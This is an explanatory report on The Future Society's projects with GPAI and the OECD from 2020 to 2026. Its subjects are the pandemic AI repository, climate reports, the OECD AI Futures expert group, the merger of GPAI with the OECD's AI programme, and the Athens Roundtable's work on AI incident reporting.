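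*Biodiversity and Artificial Intelligence* (November 2022) extended the work to a less studied subject. Most existing AI tools help conservationists do familiar tasks on a larger scale, such as identifying species in camera-trap photographs or spotting illegal logging from satellites. The experts thought this was useful but insufficient, because they saw the main obstacles to conservation as political and financial. They thought AI could play a supporting role by showing who profits from habitat loss and helping communities manage their land.

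GPAI's listed partners for these projects are the OECD, the Centre for AI and Climate, Oxford University, the conservation charity WWF, the accounting firm KPMG and Saint Joseph University. TFS is not listed as a partner, and its credited role in both was Miailhe's position as co-lead of the overall project.

The 2023 output was a report on a workshop about turning the recommendations into practical international action. GPAI attributes the workshop to its experts in general, but its list of participants includes Miailhe as a co-lead from TFS, without naming his project.

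In 2021 the experts planned a "Global Climate & AI Index" to compare countries' progress. In 2022 they planned to test AI tools with outside funding and to set up formal cooperation with the UN's scientific panels on climate and biodiversity. The publication list includes neither the index nor a report on any such test. Two years after the 48 recommendations, RAISE was still holding workshops on how to act on them.

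### From pandemic catalogue to living repository

The pandemic subgroup moved faster, and TFS did much of the work itself. In June 2021 the subgroup started a project led by Michael O'Sullivan of the University of Auckland and Paul Suetens of KU Leuven. According to GPAI's *Pandemic resilience*, the project was to turn "The Future Society catalogue" into a living repository that people could keep updating, and to evaluate one to three of the most promising tools. A call for proposals closed on 18 June, and GPAI again chose and paid TFS.

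In a call for participants, *Survey* (2021), TFS traced the project to two of its own 2020 recommendations, the central research portal and the task forces. The connection to the portal is fairly loose, since the repository was only a list of AI systems.

TFS based its survey on an OECD framework that classifies AI systems by their context, data, model and task. The OECD was consulting the public on the framework at the time, and the survey let the OECD test it on real systems. Developers had until 2 August to respond.

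The survey and TFS's own research turned up 66 systems. The 2020 catalogue was longer, but it was not limited to AI systems. TFS and the project committee added questions about users, beneficiaries and data because the OECD's categories were not enough to assess a tool's effect.

The committee then judged which systems could reach more people and help most against this pandemic or the next. It cut the 66 to 26 and chose 11 of those as the first candidates for partnership, as GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021) reports. This was a better arrangement than in 2020, when TFS both collected and scored the projects, but the separation was incomplete because TFS supported the evaluation and Hodes sat on the committee as an observer for the AI Initiative.

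### What the summaries showed

GPAI released summaries of the 11 systems for its November 2021 summit and promised 15 more. Its publication list dates the summaries to March 2022. About half of the first 11 modelled the spread of the virus, the risk of infection or the effect of measures such as masks. The others included software that detected COVID-19 in chest scans, a system for predicting protein structures and a tool that recommended moving patients out of crowded hospitals.

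TFS drew broader lessons in a blog post on the OECD's site, *Three takeaways from classifying AI systems designed to fight the COVID-19 pandemic*. University teams usually described how their systems worked but rarely whether anyone used them. Companies did the reverse, and some of their claims about use were exaggerated or false. TFS could not find some of the information it wanted, and concluded that developers would not disclose much more without new rules or incentives.

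This result is more useful than the shortlist and also casts doubt on it, because a committee can hardly judge whether a tool will work for more people without knowing how well it works now. TFS found the OECD framework reliable overall and reported a few points for improvement.

CEIMIA's *Artificial intelligence for pandemic resilience* credits TFS as an organisation and 21 individual collaborators on this first phase. They include Miailhe, Samuel Curtis and Sacha Alanoca, who had all worked on TFS's 2020 catalogue. Also listed are Adriana Bora and Bruno Kunzler, a TFS affiliate who charted how close the 66 systems were to practical use. Collaborators from outside TFS included Karine Perset and Alan Paic of the OECD.

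### What became of the repository

In 2022, the committee changed the plan to help one to three existing tools. Because so many of the systems dealt with measures such as border controls and home isolation, it decided to combine several models into one that each country could adjust to the data it had. The partners for this second phase included Carnegie Mellon University Africa, the technology company Cognizant and O'Sullivan's university, but GPAI does not name TFS among them. A report on the combined model followed in December 2023, and CEIMIA describes plans for a pilot in a sub-Saharan African country.

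The repository began as a shared spreadsheet, which GPAI published as a work in progress. In November 2022 GPAI was converting it into an online version for that month's summit. In September 2025 CEIMIA's project page still described an online directory and invited developers to submit their projects. The repository therefore appears to have outlasted TFS's contract, but the page does not show whether anyone still reviews new entries or corrects old ones.

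## Work with the OECD and GPAI's merger with its AI programme, 2021 to 2026

While GPAI's experts worked on climate and the pandemic, the OECD was building its own network of AI experts. Several people belonged to both bodies, which merged under the GPAI name in 2024. GPAI paid TFS to write reports and build the pandemic repository in 2020 and 2021, but since 2022 TFS's best-documented work with the OECD has been conferences and workshops.

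### How an OECD expert group produces a paper

The network dates from 2020 and advises the OECD's working party on AI, known as AIGO. The governments and groups that nominate the network's members renew or replace them every year. Much of the work takes place in smaller expert groups. In 2023 the OECD had groups on risk and accountability, incidents, computing and climate, and AI futures.

The Expert Group on AI Futures is the easiest to follow because the OECD published summaries of its meetings. The OECD announced the group in July 2023, with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein of the German government as co-chairs. Members met for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, usually online. They followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what they heard at a meeting but not who said it, so the summaries rarely show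 which member put forward an idea.

The group's first big task was a survey. OECD staff drew up a list of possible developments and members suggested changes, which produced 131 items: 21 benefits, 43 risks and 67 policy solutions. From August 2023 members scored every item from 0 to 10 on two scales, as the OECD explains in its summary of the September meeting:

- *Importance* was how much governments should focus on the item, given the size of its effects and how likely they were.
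- *Actionability* was how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming that they had the political will.

A risk that scored 9 for importance and 3 for actionability would count as needing "heightened attention", and one that scored high on both as a "policy opportunity". The OECD also measured how much members disagreed about each item. The assumption about political will makes the scores less useful to governments, since an item could look easy to act on even if no government wanted to. Some members thought people had given higher scores to subjects they already knew, such as AI safety.

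OECD staff then took the top fifth of items by importance, kept those in the upper half for actionability, and turned them into desirable and undesirable futures. In one desirable future, governments control the training and use of high-risk models. In an undesirable one, international competition leads countries to neglect safety. Members used these futures in a scenario exercise that November to work out which policies would make the desirable ones more likely.

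By June 2024 the group had more than 65 members, the list had shrunk to 125 items, and a draft report was ready. According to the OECD summary of that month's meeting, members would send comments, OECD staff would incorporate them, and AIGO would review the text before publication.

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published on 14 November 2024, names ten priorities each for risks, benefits and policy. The risks include more sophisticated cyberattacks and concentration of power, and the policies include clearer liability rules and "red lines" that AI must not cross. Members still disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. In June, some had asked what governments should do if it arrived by 2027, while others thought the subject already received too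 much attention. According to DeMello's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, a blog post from a group member's company, most participants at the November meeting were reluctant to make loss of control over such systems a near-term priority.

The OECD's paper on how to define an AI incident, by OECD officials Perset and Aranda (2024), went through a similar process. The expert group on incidents discussed it at six meetings, and AIGO discussed it or earlier versions at five.

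### What links TFS to the network

Miailhe is The Future Society's clearest link to the OECD. InfluenceWatch lists him as a member of the network but does not name an expert group or a paper he worked on. He also co-wrote a post for the OECD's AI blog, and the OECD includes the post in its *AI Risk & Accountability* list. Blog authors express their own views, so the post is not evidence that he had a role in OECD policy.

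There is less evidence that other TFS staff took part in OECD expert groups. The OECD's profile of Niki Iliadis, TFS's director of AI and the rule of law, lists her 2023 blog post about a TFS conference but no expert group. Nobody on the participant list for the futures group's September 2023 meeting has a TFS affiliation, though a member could have missed that meeting. There is no good basis for crediting TFS with any part of the futures report or the definition of an incident.

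People also moved between organisations. In its last list of responsible AI experts, GPAI gives Miailhe's affiliation as TFS, but lists Sacha Alanoca, who had worked on the 2020 catalogue, under Harvard and Hodes under a company called AIGC Chain. Counting everyone who ever worked at TFS would therefore exaggerate the institute's presence.

### The footprint of AI computing

Before the merger, GPAI and the OECD worked together most closely on computing and climate. Their joint study, *Measuring the environmental impacts of Artificial Intelligence compute and applications*, appeared in November 2022.

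The study separates direct from indirect effects. Direct effects come from making, transporting, operating and disposing of the equipment that runs AI. They are mostly harmful, since the equipment uses energy, water and raw materials. Indirect effects come from what people do with AI, and can be good or bad.

The main finding is that governments lack the data to add all this up. Existing figures mostly cover the electricity computers use in operation and the resulting emissions. They include much less on water, manufacturing and disposal, and AI is hard to separate from the other work a data centre does. The study recommends common measurement standards, wider data collection and more openness from companies. These proposals resemble GPAI's 2021 climate recommendations on life-cycle reporting.

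Miailhe co-led GPAI's environment project, which worked on the study with the OECD. This links TFS to the study indirectly but does not make TFS an author.

### Why GPAI joined the OECD

By 2024 the two bodies overlapped a good deal. Both based their work on the OECD AI Principles and drew on volunteer experts, often the same ones. Rossi co-chaired GPAI's Responsible AI Working Group and the OECD's futures group, and Russell, Bengio and Clara Neppel of the engineering association IEEE also took part in both. DeMello describes the merger as an effort to consolidate initiatives and resources.

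GPAI also had trouble getting governments to use its work, as its own experts' requests indicate. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* from 2022, they mainly asked for a stronger relationship with member governments. They wanted each government to choose projects to "adopt", either by joining a project's steering group or by helping to put the results into practice. Joanna Shields, who chaired the experts' plenary, called it vital that members turn the research into practical action, and asked them to trust the experts and listen to them.

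Shields also defended GPAI in the same report, writing that it had started during a pandemic and in two years had grown to 25 members and produced useful tools. She thought its value lay in bringing together independent opinions when countries were starting to write diverging rules. GPAI later said that its social media project, which TFS did not work on, had influenced the EU's AI Act and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments for AI developers.

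Funding was another weakness, because GPAI depended on volunteers and on host countries to pay for its centres. New members now pay €20,000 a year. Even if all 46 member countries paid this, the total would be €920,000, well below the C$3 million a year that Canada had offered the Montréal centre alone. The dues could help to run the partnership but could not pay for a large research programme.

### What changed for the experts

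Governments agreed to the merger in the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, GPAI now has 46 member countries, plus the European Union. All 38 OECD countries belong, along with eight others, including India, Brazil and Senegal. Much of the growth in membership since 2022 therefore came from the merger.

Senior representatives of business, unions and civil society now sit with the ministers on GPAI's Council. A plenary below the Council meets twice a year to approve the work programme and endorse policy papers, and outside organisations attend as observers. The GPAI and OECD experts now form one community of more than 500, and Tokyo has a third centre in addition to those in Paris and Montréal.

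This partly addresses the experts' complaint of 2022, because governments are more likely to use work they have ordered and approved. But it also takes away some independence, since GPAI's experts used to publish reports on their own responsibility and the new working groups follow a programme that governments approve. An outside institute such as TFS can still contribute through its staff or events, but it is less likely to get an unwelcome recommendation into a GPAI paper.

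GPAI's former website is no longer updated, but its old reports remain online in an OECD archive. The OECD notes in a disclaimer that experts planned the reports before the merger, so GPAI and OECD members did not approve them and they should not be taken as the members' position. The archive includes TFS's 2020 report on responsible AI, which GPAI describes as a supporting report "prepared for GPAI by the Future Society". The last archived publications from two projects with earlier TFS links date from November 2024. The environment project published a further guide to AI readiness for net zero, and the pandemic project published case studies of its combined model.

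### The Athens Roundtable

TFS's most regular work with the OECD is the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a yearly conference that TFS organises. The OECD was one of seven co-hosts of the fourth edition, which took place at the European Parliament in Brussels and online on 1 and 2 December 2022, according to the programme (The Future Society, 2022). The others included UNESCO, the Council of Europe and Amazon Web Services.

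The sixth edition was held at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in December 2024. The Greek news site Infocom (2024) reported that its theme was international coordination on holding AI developers and users to account. The OECD and UNESCO were partners for the seventh, held in London on 4 December 2025. The OECD did not endorse the conference's outcomes, and its blog post announcing the seventh edition, *Facing the stakes of AI together* (2025), carries a notice that the opinions in it are not those of the OECD or GPAI.

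About 140 people attended in London. After public panels in the morning, two closed sessions discussed red lines for AI and serious AI incidents. The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) connects the two subjects: incidents can show that an AI system is approaching a red line, and can provide evidence for drawing new ones. TFS had co-presented a call for global red lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The OECD's futures report had listed red lines as a priority ten months earlier.

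### From the roundtable to work on incidents

The session on incidents is most closely connected to OECD work. Earlier that year, the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) had set out 29 criteria for describing an incident. On 14 November 2025, TFS helped run a GPAI workshop on the subject in Paris. Three weeks later, 36 people from 12 countries continued the discussion in London, among them staff from the OECD, national AI safety institutes and AI companies.

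Participants could not agree on what counts as an incident. Some definitions cover only harm that has already happened, while others include near misses. They also differed over whether to count deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a deepfake, when the AI system works as designed. Widespread job losses were harder to classify because they have no single cause or date.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) recommends a broad definition of an AI incident, with duties that depend on severity. Companies would have to report severe incidents and could choose to report near misses. Governments would keep national databases, and international bodies would encourage shared ones so that countries could spot patterns early. The report also recommends minimum duties for everyone from the developer to the company using the system. Confidentiality clauses often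 stop these companies from seeing each other's data, so each can blame another when something goes wrong.

Reporting alone would not prevent much harm. Participants pointed out that regulators often lack the technical knowledge to interpret what companies disclose, or the legal power to act on it. They also disagreed about whether governments should intervene before harm occurs. TFS analysed the transcripts and wrote in its summary that the recommendations had notable support but were not a consensus. The OECD attended, but that does not make the recommendations OECD advice.

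OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that media reports of AI incidents and hazards had risen from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. Part of the rise may reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage.

### TFS's involvement up to December 2026

The Future Society announced a change of leadership in March 2024, and other people have since become more prominent in its OECD-related work. Iliadis wrote the OECD blog post announcing the sixth roundtable, *A collective effort for accountability in AI governance* (2024). Caio Machado co-wrote *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for deciding when an incident is serious enough to need international coordination.

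Machado also co-wrote TFS's May 2026 report on sharing information about incidents across borders. The report finds existing arrangements inadequate and proposes six pillars for a better system, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026). Both texts deal with a problem the OECD is working on, but neither is an OECD or GPAI publication.

Much of TFS's other recent work concerns the European Union, including its AI Act and plans for large computing centres. In August 2026, TFS published pieces on European computing capacity and on AI-enabled weapons in Africa. Its latest joint events on record with the OECD and GPAI are the Paris workshop and the London roundtable of late 2025.
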